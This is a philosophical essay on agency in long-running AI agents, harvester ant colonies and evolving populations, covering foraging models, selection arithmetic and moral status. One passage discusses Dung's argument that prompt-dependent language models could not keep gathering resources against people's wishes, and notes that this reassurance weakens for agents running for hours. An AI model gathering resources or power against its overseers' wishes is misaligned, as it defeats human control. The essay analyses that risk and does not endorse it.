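Goal-directedness comes first, because a system without goals cannot score on the rest. Dung follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in setting a low bar, counting a system as having a goal if crediting it with one helps to predict what it does. A chess program meets this standard, but a pocket calculator does not, because there is no state it keeps seeking out.

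A more demanding form of goal-directedness requires the system to represent outcomes and their value separately from its actions. Psychologists test for this in animals by devaluing an outcome. They might train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpleasant to it away from the lever, and then see whether it still presses. A rat that presses to get the food will stop, while one that presses out of habit will continue for a while. This test changes the value of the outcome, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test changes which outcome an action leads to.

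In the strict sense, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. The shop's agent has more agency than the bare network, because it scores higher on autonomy, efficacy and planning and no lower on the other two. A cat acts on physical things without help and picks up preferences that nobody gave it, while the agent can probably plan a longer series of steps. Neither has more agency than the other, and Dung thinks it would be a mistake to insist on ranking them.

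A profile does not settle disputes about whole systems, because people still have to decide what to score, but it makes it easier to see where they disagree. For example, Barandiaran and Almendros could accept most of the shop agent's scores and still say that none of the five dimensions measures whether the agent has a stake in anything.

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, asks whether artificial systems can act at all and, if so, how. Wong notes that people talk about AI as if it were always doing things, though nobody has examined the question systematically, and proposes to study a system's architecture as well as its behaviour. Language models are a good reason to study both, because a user cannot tell from a single reply whether a system learned something from the context, from a stored note or in last month's training, and these belong to different systems.

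### What hours of unattended work have changed

Most of these verdicts came before software agents could be relied on for long tasks. Floridi wrote about the ChatGPT of early 2023. Barandiaran and Almendros wrote in 2024, when projects such as AutoGPT were about a year old. Dung's article appeared in a 2025 journal volume, but its main examples are chatbots from around 2023. By 2026, developers were leaving agents to work for hours on a single instruction.

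Barandiaran and Almendros saw an obstacle to letting language models work unattended. In a conversation, the user catches the mistakes, but an unattended agent builds on them. Their example is a baking robot with 98% accuracy that still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and one failure ruins the result, a task of 50 steps succeeds about 36% of the time. If the agent checks its work and repairs nine failures out of ten, each step is effectively 99.8% reliable, and the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. A model that makes occasional mistakes can therefore still be reliable on long tasks if it can test its work and act on the results.

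| Premise | Who relied on it | For the long-running agents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It acts only when a person prompts it | Dung; Barandiaran and Almendros | Overtaken after the first instruction; still true of the bare network |
| It cannot affect the world without a person | Dung, of models with no additions | Overtaken, since agents run commands themselves |
| It does not notice errors unless someone asks | Barandiaran and Almendros | Overtaken in practice, though developers built or trained the checking into it |
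| It cannot learn from experience as it goes | Formosa and colleagues | Overtaken, through contexts and notes; the weights still stay fixed |
| Other people gave it its objectives | Barandiaran and Almendros; Formosa and colleagues | Stands, though it sets many intermediate goals |
| It does not maintain itself, and nothing is at stake for it | Barandiaran and Almendros | Stands |
| It does not understand | Floridi | The three criteria cannot decide this |

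The claim about learning was already doubtful in 2025. Formosa and colleagues cite Floridi for the phrase "agency without intelligence" and say in the same sentence that language models cannot learn from real-time experiences. Yet Floridi had used learning to distinguish this kind of agency from that of a wave. Each is right about part of the system, since a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation but its responses can adapt to what was said earlier in it.

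Dung had ranked efficacy by how directly a system acts on physical things. A program that acts in a virtual world, such as a video game, scores low on his scale. That ranking seems less natural for an agent that can cancel a shop's orders or pay its suppliers. Dung also used the missing dimensions to explain why the language models he discussed seemed unlikely to seize power for themselves. He reasoned that a system that depends on people to prompt it cannot keep gathering resources against their wishes. This reassurance no longer applies to agents that run for hours, though people can still stop them. Dung also warned that a system without autonomy or efficacy might acquire them.

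None of this refutes Barandiaran and Almendros, who expected that language models with suitable extensions might soon count as "autonomous agents" in the sense of automatic systems that get through a series of tasks efficiently. They denied agency in a stricter sense, and a system's ability to work for longer is no evidence against that denial. Someone who relies on Floridi and Sanders's criteria has more reason to change her mind, because the network, the conversation and the shop's agent differ in autonomy and adaptability.

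### Agency and moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. On the most common view, this depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Some philosophers think that a certain kind of agency would be enough even without consciousness. Dung does not commit himself to their view, but he uses his dimensions to ask which kind of agency would be enough.

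A system needs minimal goal-directedness to have the interests that agency could provide, but this is not enough, since it doesn't show that anything matters to the system. Planning adds interests in the more distant future, which may help explain why it is wrong to kill someone who has plans, but it doesn't show that the interests matter either. Dung considers intentionality the most promising candidate for showing that they do. A being that can reflect on its interests and endorse them has begun to care about them, and one might hold that this makes them matter morally.

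Formosa and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, a moral agent to whom we owe nothing. They adopt James Moor's four levels of ethical machine and illustrate them with toasters. At the first level, a toaster merely burns people. At the second, it has a warning light because its designers thought about safety. At the third, it would turn on the light because it had deliberated and concluded that it ought to warn people. At the fourth, it would also be conscious and have free will. They think a third-level system that could weigh moral considerations in a wide range of new cases might be a limited moral agent without being conscious.

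In their view, moral patients, the beings to whom we have duties, must be conscious, because a being has to register that something is promoting or frustrating its interests. Registering this need not involve pleasure or pain. They mention the philosophers' "Vulcan", who feels neither but is still aware that its plans have failed. They admit that the link between consciousness and moral status needs more defence than they give it, and that ecosystems may be a counterexample.

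Floridi and Sanders called an agent that is not also a patient "utterly unrealistic", because nothing could affect it, but this does not answer Formosa and colleagues. Any interactive system can be affected, including the shop's agent, since somebody can delete its notes. But whether deleting them could wrong the agent depends on what makes something a patient. For Floridi, a patient is whatever receives a moral action, which includes much more than conscious beings.

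The disagreement would matter in practice if developers built an agent that examined its own goals, dropped some and endorsed others, but had no experiences. Its interests might count on the view that Dung describes, but not on the view of Formosa and colleagues. The agent's statements about itself would not help much because, as Formosa and colleagues point out, a language model can produce the words "I respect myself" without any capacity for self-respect. We would also have to ask whose interests they were. If the agent wrote in its notes that it wanted to finish a project, the wish might belong to the conversation that produced the words, to the agent that will read them next week, or to neither.

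## The ant colony, which outlives its workers

A colony of the red harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, lives for 20 to 30 years, but each worker lives for only about one. The biologist Deborah Gordon has studied a population of these colonies in the desert near Rodeo, New Mexico, since the 1980s, and knows their ages from a yearly census. *Nest Entrance Architecture and the Regulation of Foraging Activity* (Gordon, 2025) reports that a colony has about 2,000 workers when it is two years old and about 10,000 when it is five. It then stays that size, usually in the same nest, for the rest of its life. A colony that reaches 25 has therefore had more than 200,000 workers.

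The ants seen outside the nest probably change faster still. Kwapich and Tschinkel (2015) found in *Limited flexibility and unusual longevity shape forager allocation* that foragers of a related species, the Florida harvester ant, die within 27 days of starting to forage. But the colony's single queen is not replaced. She founds the colony and lays all the eggs that become its workers, and the colony lasts only as long as she does.

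### How the ants regulate foraging

Harvester ants eat seeds that wind and floods scatter over the ground. Foragers lose water in the dry air, and the colony gets water from the fat in the seeds, so it has to spend water to obtain more. No ant directs the others or keeps track of how the colony is doing. The number of ants outside depends on a series of meetings:

1. Soon after sunrise a small group of workers, the patrollers, go out and explore. Their safe return prompts the first foragers to leave.
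2. Each forager searches until it finds a seed, then takes it straight back to the nest. When seeds are plentiful, searches are short and foragers return sooner.
3. In the entrance tunnel and the chamber below it, the returning forager touches antennae with ants that are waiting to go out.
4. The more often a waiting ant meets successful foragers, the more likely it is to leave. If none return for several minutes, it tends to go back down into the nest.

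The waiting ants respond to smell. In *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions*, Greene, Pinter-Wollman and Gordon (2013) put artificial ants coated with various odours into nests and found that foraging increased only when the odours of a forager and of food were combined.

Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, tested whether returning ants control departures. In each of 62 trials, they filmed a colony's trails for 20 minutes and prevented returning foragers from entering the nest between the fourth and seventh minutes. Fewer ants then left the nest, and departures took some time to recover after the foragers could return.

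### The update rule

Prabhakar and colleagues also built a model of how each returning forager changes the rate at which other ants leave. The model divides time into short, equal slots and updates that rate in each one:

α<sub>*n*</sub> = max(α<sub>*n*−1</sub> − *qD*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *cA*<sub>*n*</sub> − *d*, α<sub>min</sub>)

*D*<sub>*n*</sub> ~ Poisson(α<sub>*n*</sub>)

Here α<sub>*n*</sub> is the expected number of ants leaving in slot *n*, and *A*<sub>*n*</sub> is the number that return with food. *D*<sub>*n*</sub> is the number that actually leave, which varies randomly around α<sub>*n*</sub>. Each returning forager raises α by *c*, and each departure lowers it by *q*, because another ant needs time to move up the crowded tunnel. α also falls by *d* in each slot, but never below α<sub>min</sub>, since a few ants leave even when none return.

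Prabhakar and colleagues set *q* at 0.05, *d* at 0 and α<sub>min</sub> at 0.01 ants per second, then looked for the value of *c* between 0.01 and 0.25 that best fitted each trial. For example, if *c* is 0.1 and a slot is one second, a rate of 0.50 changes to 0.50 − 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.65 when one ant left in the last second and two now return. The chance that at least one ant leaves in this second is then about 48%. If no ants had returned, the rate would have dropped to 0.45, and nine more departures without a return would have lowered it to the minimum.

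When the rate is steady, the gains and losses cancel, so about *c*/*q* ants leave for each one that returns. With *q* at 0.05, foraging grows if *c* is 0.1, because about two ants leave for each one that returns, but it dwindles if *c* is below 0.05, because departures then fall below returns.

The simulated departures followed the returns more closely than the real departures did. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to influences that the model omits, such as the weather and the shape of each nest.

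### Dry days, year after year

Humidity affects how strongly the ants respond to one another. Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013), in *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*, repeated the removal experiment in 94 trials with 17 colonies over three years and found that *c* was higher on humid days. If *c* fell from 0.1 to 0.05 on a dry day, the step calculated above would give a rate of 0.55 instead of 0.65.

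The colonies differed consistently in how many ants foraged, but not significantly in *c*. The difference in foraging may begin with the patrollers. In *Colony variation in the collective regulation of foraging by harvester ants*, Gordon, Guetz and colleagues (2011) found that colonies differ in the baseline rate at which patrollers leave, and that this rate predicts foraging activity. The later experiment is limited evidence that differences persist, because only five of its 17 colonies took part in more than one year.

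Gordon, Steiner and colleagues (2023) followed more colonies for longer in *Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss*. In August of five years between 2016 and 2021, they counted the foragers crossing a line near each nest in 30 seconds, on 7 to 11 days a year. They compared each colony's counts on the driest and the most humid days. Of 93 colonies observed in at least two years, 35 cut foraging by at least 20% on dry days in most of those years, 22 never did so or did so in less than a third of their years, and 35 fell in between. These groups total 92, which leaves one colony unaccounted for.

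These counts alone are weaker evidence of persistence than they look, because 42 of the colonies were observed in only two years. If every colony had an even chance of cutting back each year, regardless of what it did before, about 33 would have done so in most years. With a 40% chance, about 22 would. The real chance was probably below even, because the typical reduction was under 20% in most years. The 35 colonies therefore suggest some persistence. In a separate statistical test, colonies also differed in their response to humidity even within the groups Gordon and colleagues had sorted them into.

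Workers live for about a year, so whatever persisted was carried on by new ants. The resemblance between colonies and their offspring makes chance a less likely explanation, and is also evidence about what carries the response.

### Young and old colonies

Gordon also disturbed colonies of different ages to see how they reacted. Her methods included stacking toothpicks on the mound, blocking foraging trails and removing ants (*Life in the Colonies*, Stanford Magazine, 2002). According to her 2015 review, *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, older, larger colonies reacted more steadily and predictably from week to week than younger, smaller ones. The review does not give the size of this difference.

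Individual experience cannot explain why old colonies behave more steadily than young ones, because their workers are no older. Gordon suggests that the number of ants matters, since it affects how often they meet. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 foragers a minute return to a young colony and 100 to an old one, at random moments. The number of returns in a minute will typically vary by about 4.5 in the young colony, or 22%, and by 10 in the old one, or 10%. The ants waiting in the old colony would therefore get a steadier signal, even if ants in both colonies respond by the same rule.

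The nest's structure may help too. In 2024 Gordon counted an average of 1.7 entrances per colony in 51 colonies aged five years or more, and 1.3 in 40 younger ones. Several narrow tunnels may produce more head-on meetings than one wide tunnel, though nobody has yet measured the effect on how often the ants meet.

Age also affects which ants do what. In small colonies, nest-maintenance workers often switch to foraging and back. In large colonies, different ants do the two jobs when conditions are stable. Gordon nevertheless objects to calling this a division of labour, because workers change tasks when conditions change and do not need years of practice at any one task. A colony can therefore replace its workers more easily than an orchestra can replace a violinist, who must already know how to play.

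### Which changes are changes of rule

Whether a returning forager is a stimulus depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is the nest and the ants inside it, each return is a stimulus. If the system includes all the colony's ants, wherever they are, a return is an internal event, and the stimuli are things like seeds, sunlight and dry air. The second boundary is more natural for the colony as a whole, since a forager still belongs to the colony while it is out looking for seeds.

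With that boundary, the colony is interactive, because it responds to the weather and the food supply and removes seeds from the desert. It also shows autonomy in Floridi and Sanders's sense. On 504 of the 3,514 occasions when Gordon and colleagues checked a colony between 2016 and 2021, it was not foraging. On some of those days, all the ants stayed too deep in the nest to detect the day's humidity. Gordon and colleagues suspect that this happens when a colony has collected plenty of food over the previous few days. If so, the colony switches from foraging to resting because of its own stores, without a stimulus from that day's weather.

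Adaptability is harder to establish because the number of ants outside can change greatly while the rule stays the same. In the model, α is part of the state and *c* is part of the rule. The table separates the changes by what an observer records.

| What changes | Over what period | Recording only returns and departures | Recording more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of ants leaving | Seconds to minutes | A change of state | A change of state |
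| The effect of each returning forager | Hours to days | A change of rule | A fixed response to humidity, perhaps |
| The humidity at which foraging falls | Years | A change of rule | A response to the year's weather or stored food, perhaps |
| Steadiness after a disturbance | The colony's early years | A change of rule | An effect of colony size, perhaps |

*Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system* (Pagliara, Gordon and Leonard, 2018) proposes how the rule could change during a morning. Conditions inside the nest stay constant, so a forager learns how hot and dry it is only by going out. In the model, its first trip changes its "volatility", or sensitivity to meetings with returning foragers. As more ants gain this experience, the colony becomes more or less responsive. Foraging continues at a steady rate above a critical volatility and stops below it. If this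 is right, the colony's interactions change its rule for the rest of the day, much as a chatbot's context does until the conversation ends.

A longer-lasting change may have occurred between 2016 and 2018. In 2018, a humid year, many colonies cut back on foraging when daily maximum humidity was about 70%. In 2016 they had foraged heavily at that level and cut back only when it was much drier. Gordon and colleagues infer that colonies respond to humidity relative to recent levels that year. But a colony's rule has changed only if the same state and input produce a different result, and the colonies may have been in different states because the food supply also varies between years.

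A colony's response to dry days persists as its workers are replaced, which is evidence that the colony continues as one thing. This persistence is not evidence of adaptability, because the rule behind the response stays the same.

### What carries the response

The best evidence suggests that a colony's way of regulating foraging comes from its queen. Gordon and her colleagues used genetic markers to match parent colonies with the colonies founded by their queens' daughters. Gordon reports that offspring colonies resembled their parent colonies in how they regulated foraging, especially in which days they cut back. Young queens fly far from home before they dig a nest, so the two colonies live in separate nests and their workers have no contact. The simplest explanation is some kind of inheritance, either through genes or through something else the queen passes on, perhaps in the contents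 of her eggs.

Colonies also differ physically in ways that genes could influence. Workers from colonies that cut back on foraging in dry weather tolerate water loss less well, and the colonies differ in the activity of genes connected with dopamine, a chemical that affects signalling between nerve cells.

The nest is another possible carrier, since it outlasts the workers and its shape affects how they meet. Gordon excavated one old colony whose entrance chamber formed a loop, where outgoing ants could keep meeting returning ones. Location does not seem to explain why some colonies forage less on dry days, because those colonies live all over the site. Nest shape could still explain it, but offspring colonies dig their own nests and still resemble their parents.

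Red wood ants pass a habit from old workers to new ones through contact. Aeon's *An ant colony has memories that its individual members don’t have* (2019) describes Rainer Rosengren's research on these ants, which follow trails to the same trees year after year. In spring an older ant takes a younger one along its usual trail, so the trail stays in use after the older ant dies. Nobody has shown that harvester ants pass on their response to dry days this way, though their generations overlap enough to make it possible.

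Moving pupae between colonies that respond differently could help to separate these explanations. If the adults that emerged behaved like their sisters in their original colony, the difference would probably be inherited. If they behaved like the ants around them, it would probably come from contact or the nest, and moving a whole colony into a new nest could then distinguish those two.

The answer affects whether the colony can keep what it learns. The queen's genes can preserve a response for 25 years, but they do not change with her workers' experience, whereas contact between workers could preserve a new response. Researchers could test this by blocking one of a colony's trails for a year and then reopening it. If workers born after the reopening still avoided the trail, while workers in undisturbed colonies used theirs, the colony would have kept a learned rule even as its workers were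 replaced.

### One individual or many simple responses

Some biologists call an ant colony a superorganism, a single living individual made up of many animals. The strongest reason is that reproduction happens at the level of the colony. Workers are sterile, and a colony reproduces when its young queens and males mate with those of other colonies and the queens found new colonies. Gordon and colleagues therefore treat the colony as a reproductive individual, on which natural selection can act. The colony also has something like a cell's organisational closure, since the queen produces the workers, who feed her and raise the next workers. It would therefore have a good claim to meet both Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions and Floridi and Sanders's.

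AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 10*, from Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson's book, compares an ant colony to a plant because the colony stays in one place and, under stress, can return to the size and make-up of a younger colony. It also mentions a comparison with fungi, which grow as networks of partly independent units.

One can object that the colony does nothing beyond what its ants do in response to their surroundings. The model of harvester ant foraging has only four parameters and does not represent the colony's needs. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* describes the same kind of feedback in engineered systems that few people would call organisms. Earlier work on other ants suggested that a forager decides when to leave the nest by sensing how much food it is carrying and how fast that amount is changing. But Baltiansky, Frankel and colleagues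 (2023) showed in *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency* that a simpler rule for how the forager moves around the nest could produce the same result.

A colony's behaviour is not the sum of what its ants would do separately. A waiting forager that meets no returning ones tends to go back down into the nest, so a hundred isolated foragers would not each forage at a hundredth of the colony's rate. Gordon similarly argues that changes in a colony after a disturbance are not just its ants' memories added up, any more than a person's memories belong to single neurons. The ants' responses and meetings together probably do produce everything the colony does, but the colony could still be an agent on a functional account, since Alice's behaviour depends on her neurons in the same way.

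A colony-level description is useful for predicting behavior beyond the lives of the current workers. Someone who has seen a colony forage less on dry days for several years has some reason to expect the same on dry days next August, when nearly all the foragers will be ants that have not yet hatched. A description of the current workers' habits would not support that prediction without some account of how the colony produces new workers.

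A single worker can be an agent too. It searches for a seed, finds its way home and may change how readily it goes out again after a dry trip. The queen may carry the colony's response without taking any part in it. She stays deep in the nest and gives no orders, and if she died in July, the foragers would presumably still forage less on the next dry morning.

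## Evolving populations, natural and computational

Harvester ant colonies reproduce, so they form a population too. If the desert near Rodeo became drier over several centuries, colonies that cut back on foraging in dry weather might found more daughter colonies than the others. The population would then forage less on dry days than it used to, even if no colony had changed its response. It would have adapted to the drought, in the everyday sense, by replacing its members. We can more easily judge whether that makes a population an agent by considering a simpler one, in which we can calculate every change.

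### Two types in wet and dry years

Imagine a population of annual plants, half of type A and half of type B. The plants die each winter, and their seeds grow into plants of the parent's type. A type's fitness is the average number of offspring per plant. In wet years it is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and in dry years it is the other way round. If *p* is A's share and *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> are the fitnesses, A's share in the next generation is

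*p*′ = *p* *w*<sub>A</sub> / (*p* *w*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*) *w*<sub>B</sub>)

A wet year takes A's share from 0.5 to 0.6. In the following dry year, A's 0.6 shrinks to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and B's 0.4 grows to 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, so each type again makes up half the population. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes the same rule as a change in share, Δ*p* = *sp*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *sp*), where *s* is A's proportional advantage. In a wet year *s* is 0.5, because 1.2 is 50% more than 0.8, and the formula gives the same rise of 0.1.

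No plant changed type in either year, so any adaptation belongs to the population. The population responds to the weather. Real plants shade the soil and use up its water, so a real population would also act on its surroundings and therefore be interactive.

The population would also be autonomous, at least in the way that a pendulum is. If types A and B were equally fit and there were only ten plants, chance would decide which plants left more seeds. If each new plant is as likely to be A as B, the next generation of ten has about a 25% chance of containing exactly five of each. Biologists call such chance changes drift, and drift can happen without any change in the weather.

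Whether the population counts as adaptable depends on what the observer records. Suppose an observer tracks the weather and the total number of plants, but not their types. The first wet year leaves the total unchanged, because A's gain equals B's loss. If the next year is also wet, the population grows by 4%, because A now has the larger share. The same total and weather have led to different results, so the transition rule appears to have changed. If the observer also records the shares, the formula above covers every year and the rule stays the same, as MENACE's did for anyone who counted the beads.

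### The same arithmetic as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule revises the probability of a hypothesis when evidence arrives. It multiplies the hypothesis's earlier probability by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, then rescales so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1. The formula for the plants is the same calculation, with shares in place of probabilities and fitnesses in place of the chances of the evidence.

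For example, someone has a bag of balls that she knows is either bag A, in which 60% of the balls are red and the rest blue, or bag B, in which 40% are red. She draws one ball at a time and puts it back. Only the ratio of the chances matters, and 0.6 to 0.4 is the same ratio as 1.2 to 0.8.

| Plants | A's share | Balls | Probability of bag A |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | Before any draw | 0.5 |
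| After a wet year | 0.6 | After a red ball | 0.6 |
| After a dry year | 0.5 | After a blue ball | 0.5 |

The parallel shows how a population can carry information about its past. Ten wet years in a row would raise A's share to about 98%, and ten dry years would then bring it back to half. The shares record how many more wet years than dry ones there have been, but not their order. Thirty wet years and twenty dry ones produce the same shares as ten wet years.

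But the bag does not change between draws, so the person drawing balls is right to become more confident as the evidence mounts. The weather does change, and when ten wet years have left a population almost entirely A, a dry year will shrink it by about 19%, whereas a population with equal shares would have kept its size. The two procedures also share a weakness. A hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and a type that has died out stays extinct unless a mutation or a seed from elsewhere brings it back.

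The parallel does not make the population adaptable at the level that includes its shares, because the person with the bag also follows one rule throughout once her probabilities count as part of her state.

### Changes in how new types arise

A population can also change how it produces the new types that selection acts on. *Evolutionary Connectionism* argues more generally that variation, selection and inheritance can themselves evolve.

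The mutation rate is the simplest example. In an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* have grown separately in the same sugar solution. Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski (1997), in *Evolution of High Mutation Rates in Experimental Populations of E. coli*, reported that three of the twelve had evolved much higher mutation rates than their ancestor's within 10,000 generations. A faulty DNA repair gene rarely helps a bacterium directly, but its carriers produce more mutations, and when one of these is useful, the faulty gene spreads with it.

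Such a change affects how the population will respond to conditions it has not yet met. If one cell in 100 million becomes resistant to a certain virus in each generation, a population of a million cells produces a resistant cell about once in 100 generations. With a mutation rate 100 times higher, it produces about one in every generation. Two populations that look identical could therefore respond very differently to the same virus. Someone who also recorded the repair genes would call this another change in the shares of different cells, here those with good and bad repair. As with the plants, the change of rule depends on the level, but here it disappears only if the observer looks at something other than the traits that selection acts on.

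Evolution can also change how an embryo or seedling develops into an adult, and so which traits vary together. If separate genes control the lengths of an animal's left and right legs, a mutation that lengthens one leg makes the animal limp. If one gene controls both, a mutation can lengthen them equally. When animals with matching legs do better over many generations, evolution can favour the shared control, and later mutations are then more likely to produce animals that can run.

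In *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014) simulated organisms that developed through a network of genes that switched one another on and off. Selection favoured different patterns of traits at different times. The evolved networks could reproduce whole patterns that selection had favoured in the past, even from a partial or corrupted start, and could combine parts of old patterns into new ones. They could do this because when two traits do well together, selection tends to strengthen the links between genes that make those traits appear together. Models of memory in the brain use a similar rule, which strengthens the connection between nerve cells that are active at the same time.

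Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, build on results of this kind. Learning theory explains how a series of small adjustments can store past experience and use it to direct later behaviour towards good outcomes, and they argue that evolution can do the same. They suggest that this may explain how populations become better at evolving, how ecosystems become organised, and how separate individuals combined to form new kinds of individuals, as cells did in the first animals.

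If they are right, lineages learn in a sense that goes beyond the plants' changing shares. What lineages learn is also stored differently from the plants' record of wet years, which exists only in the mixture and not in any single seed. A developmental link between two legs is in the genes of every animal that has it, so one pregnant female could carry it to an island and found a population there. Each animal carries the whole rule, although the rule changed over many generations and not during any animal's life.

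### Passing up a gain

Watson has since proposed a more demanding test in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2024). He connects agency with delayed gratification, the ability to forgo short-term gains, or put up with short-term stress, and do better in the long term. The ability belongs to the whole system, not just to its parts or its designer, if the system acquired it through experience by changing how its parts are related. *Syntactic Autonomy* sets a similar requirement for a strong sense of agency, that an agent can step out of the dynamics of its environment and make a decision that may go against them.

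Ordinary selection fails this test, as a third type of plant shows. Type C has a fitness of 0.99 in both wet and dry years. If wet and dry years alternate, A and B each shrink to 96% of their numbers over two years, while C shrinks only to 98%, so it gradually takes over. But C loses ground to A in every wet year. If they start with equal numbers, after 36 wet years in a row there is about one C plant for every thousand of A. C could easily die out just before the dry spell in which the population would have needed it, whereas a gardener with a long-range forecast would have kept some C seeds.

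Selection favours the prudent-looking C plants in alternating years and eliminates them in a long wet spell, and the same formula describes both outcomes. Selection never gives up a gain this year for a larger one later.

Evolved development can also help when two changes are useful together but harmful separately, so that selection eliminates each before the other arrives. If past environments have linked the two traits, one mutation can produce both changes, and the population reaches the better combination without passing through the worse forms. This depends on relations among genes that the lineage acquired through experience, though it is not quite delayed gratification, because the population avoids the loss instead of enduring it. By Watson's test, the case for agency is therefore stronger for a lineage with evolved development than for a population in which only the proportions of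 types change.

### Treating evolved things, or selection, as agents

Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, observes that popular culture often treats evolution as something like an agent, with "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. Biologists also describe organisms as if they were agents. A biologist may say, for instance, that female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the offspring will not survive and don't want to waste resources on them. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguished the two practices in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review of the same title, Okasha thinks that treating the products of selection as agents is often justified, but that treating selection itself as an agent tends to overreach and cause confusion.

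Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, holds that Darwinism rules out evolution being directed at a goal but is compatible with goal-directed behaviour in the organisms that evolution produces. The spines of a cactus can serve the plant's survival even though nothing aimed at producing them.

Okasha finds no general theoretical justification for assuming that selection maximises fitness, though people sometimes describe this as its aim. Selection can even lower average fitness, as it does in a population of cooperators, who do something costly that benefits everyone, and free riders, who do not. If *c* is the cooperators' share of the population, a cooperator has a fitness of 0.7 + 0.6*c* and a free rider 0.9 + 0.6*c*. A population made up only of cooperators would grow by 30% in a generation. When half are cooperators, the fitnesses are 1.0 and 1.2, and the population grows by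 10%. But free riders always have the higher fitness, so they spread until almost no cooperators remain. Average fitness is then about 0.9, and the population shrinks by about 10% in every generation.

Okasha holds that an evolved thing counts as an agent in this extended sense only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. For an organism, that goal is its own fitness. Some flowering plants lack complete unity because genes in their mitochondria, which offspring inherit only through the seed, make the plant's male parts sterile. The sterility helps spread those genes but is hard to describe as a goal of the plant. Okasha thinks conflict among members also prevents most groups from being agents, with the exception only of groups that resemble superorganisms.

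A population under selection usually lacks unity of purpose, because selection works through differences in its members' success. In a wet year, the A plants' success reduces the B plants' share of the population. The case for unity of purpose is stronger for an ant colony, because its sterile workers can pass on their genes only by helping the queen's offspring.

Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can settle such cases. If it had to be complete, hardly any organism would have it, because conflicts between genes are common. If it comes in degrees, as it does in human beings with mixed motives, we need to know how much is enough. One could still describe the plant as an agent that tolerates its mitochondria's behaviour. This is a fair objection to using unity of purpose as a sharp test. It gives less support for treating the two-type population as an agent, because the members have no common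 goal to which their conflicts could be exceptions.

### Whether the population is one thing

A population can be an agent only if some fact, or at least some good reason, settles which organisms belong to it. Roberta Millstein (2009), in *Populations as Individuals*, argues that if any set of organisms could count as a population, selection would be as arbitrary as the choice of set.

Two valleys, too far apart for seeds or pollen to pass between them, could each hold 100 plants, all of type A in the first and all of type B in the second. If good rain in the first valley raises A to 150 plants while B stays at 100, A's share of the combined total rises from 0.5 to 0.6, as in the original example, although neither type has affected the other. Millstein looks for a population's boundary in the organisms' causal interactions, especially those that affect survival and reproduction. She draws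 on the view, associated with Michael Ghiselin and David Hull, that a species is an individual with a beginning, an end and parts, rather than a class of similar things.

This determines where the boundary is without leaving it to the observer. But a population that is an individual in Millstein's sense need not be one in the sense that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require, because its members can interact without maintaining the population as a whole.

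Arthur argues that adaptation can occur even without a population or reproduction, wherever a system's features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and each new state tends to last about as long as recent ones. Arthur calls this process cumulative selection and treats natural selection as one kind of it.

The main illustration is a lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, that has to spell a phrase. Spinning all the wheels once a second until the phrase appears by chance would take about 10<sup>25</sup> years on average. If each correct letter stays fixed, the average wait is about ten minutes when the letters have to come in order, and about a minute and a half when they can come in any order. This works with a single lock and requires no copying. Correct letters need not stay fixed forever, but if they are lost too often, the search becomes effectively random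 again.

Cumulative selection can also occur in a whole whose parts are replaced. Pando is a grove of quaking aspen in Utah that covers about 40 hectares and grows from a single root system. Its stems die and new ones come up within 30 to 40 metres of old ones, so the grove can slowly become denser where the soil is good and grazing is light. Arthur points out that if new stems came up anywhere, the favourable patches would fill only by chance.

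Arthur's general condition is less closely tied to being well adapted than it may seem. In Arthur's weak-selection approximation, the shares change at a rate of *sp*(1 − *p*), which is equally slow when the fitter type makes up 1% of the population and when it makes up 99%. A population can therefore remain poorly suited to its environment for a long time.

Arthur does not claim that everything under cumulative selection is an agent, and the lock example is a good reason not to claim this. Arthur also counts training a neural network as cumulative selection on its weights, while conceding that the changes are not purely random. If cumulative selection were enough for agency, a single training run would be an agent, regardless of what the finished network could do.

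In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) separate selection from agency. A chemical pattern can undergo selection if it varies, if some versions last longer than others, and if something reconstructs it. They deny that such a pattern is an agent if it lacks the kind of closure that a living cell has. They also require an agent to have an internal organisation that it maintains itself and that adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in light of what may happen next.

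They apply the same standard to collectives. A claim that a group is an agent needs evidence that the group itself regenerates what constrains its activity, that it has its own norm of survival, and that it senses and acts in ways that its members' agency does not fully account for. The plant population seems to fail this standard. Each plant repairs its own leaves and makes its own seeds, but if a landslide buried half the A plants, nothing in the population would work to restore A's share, and the next generation would start from the new mixture.

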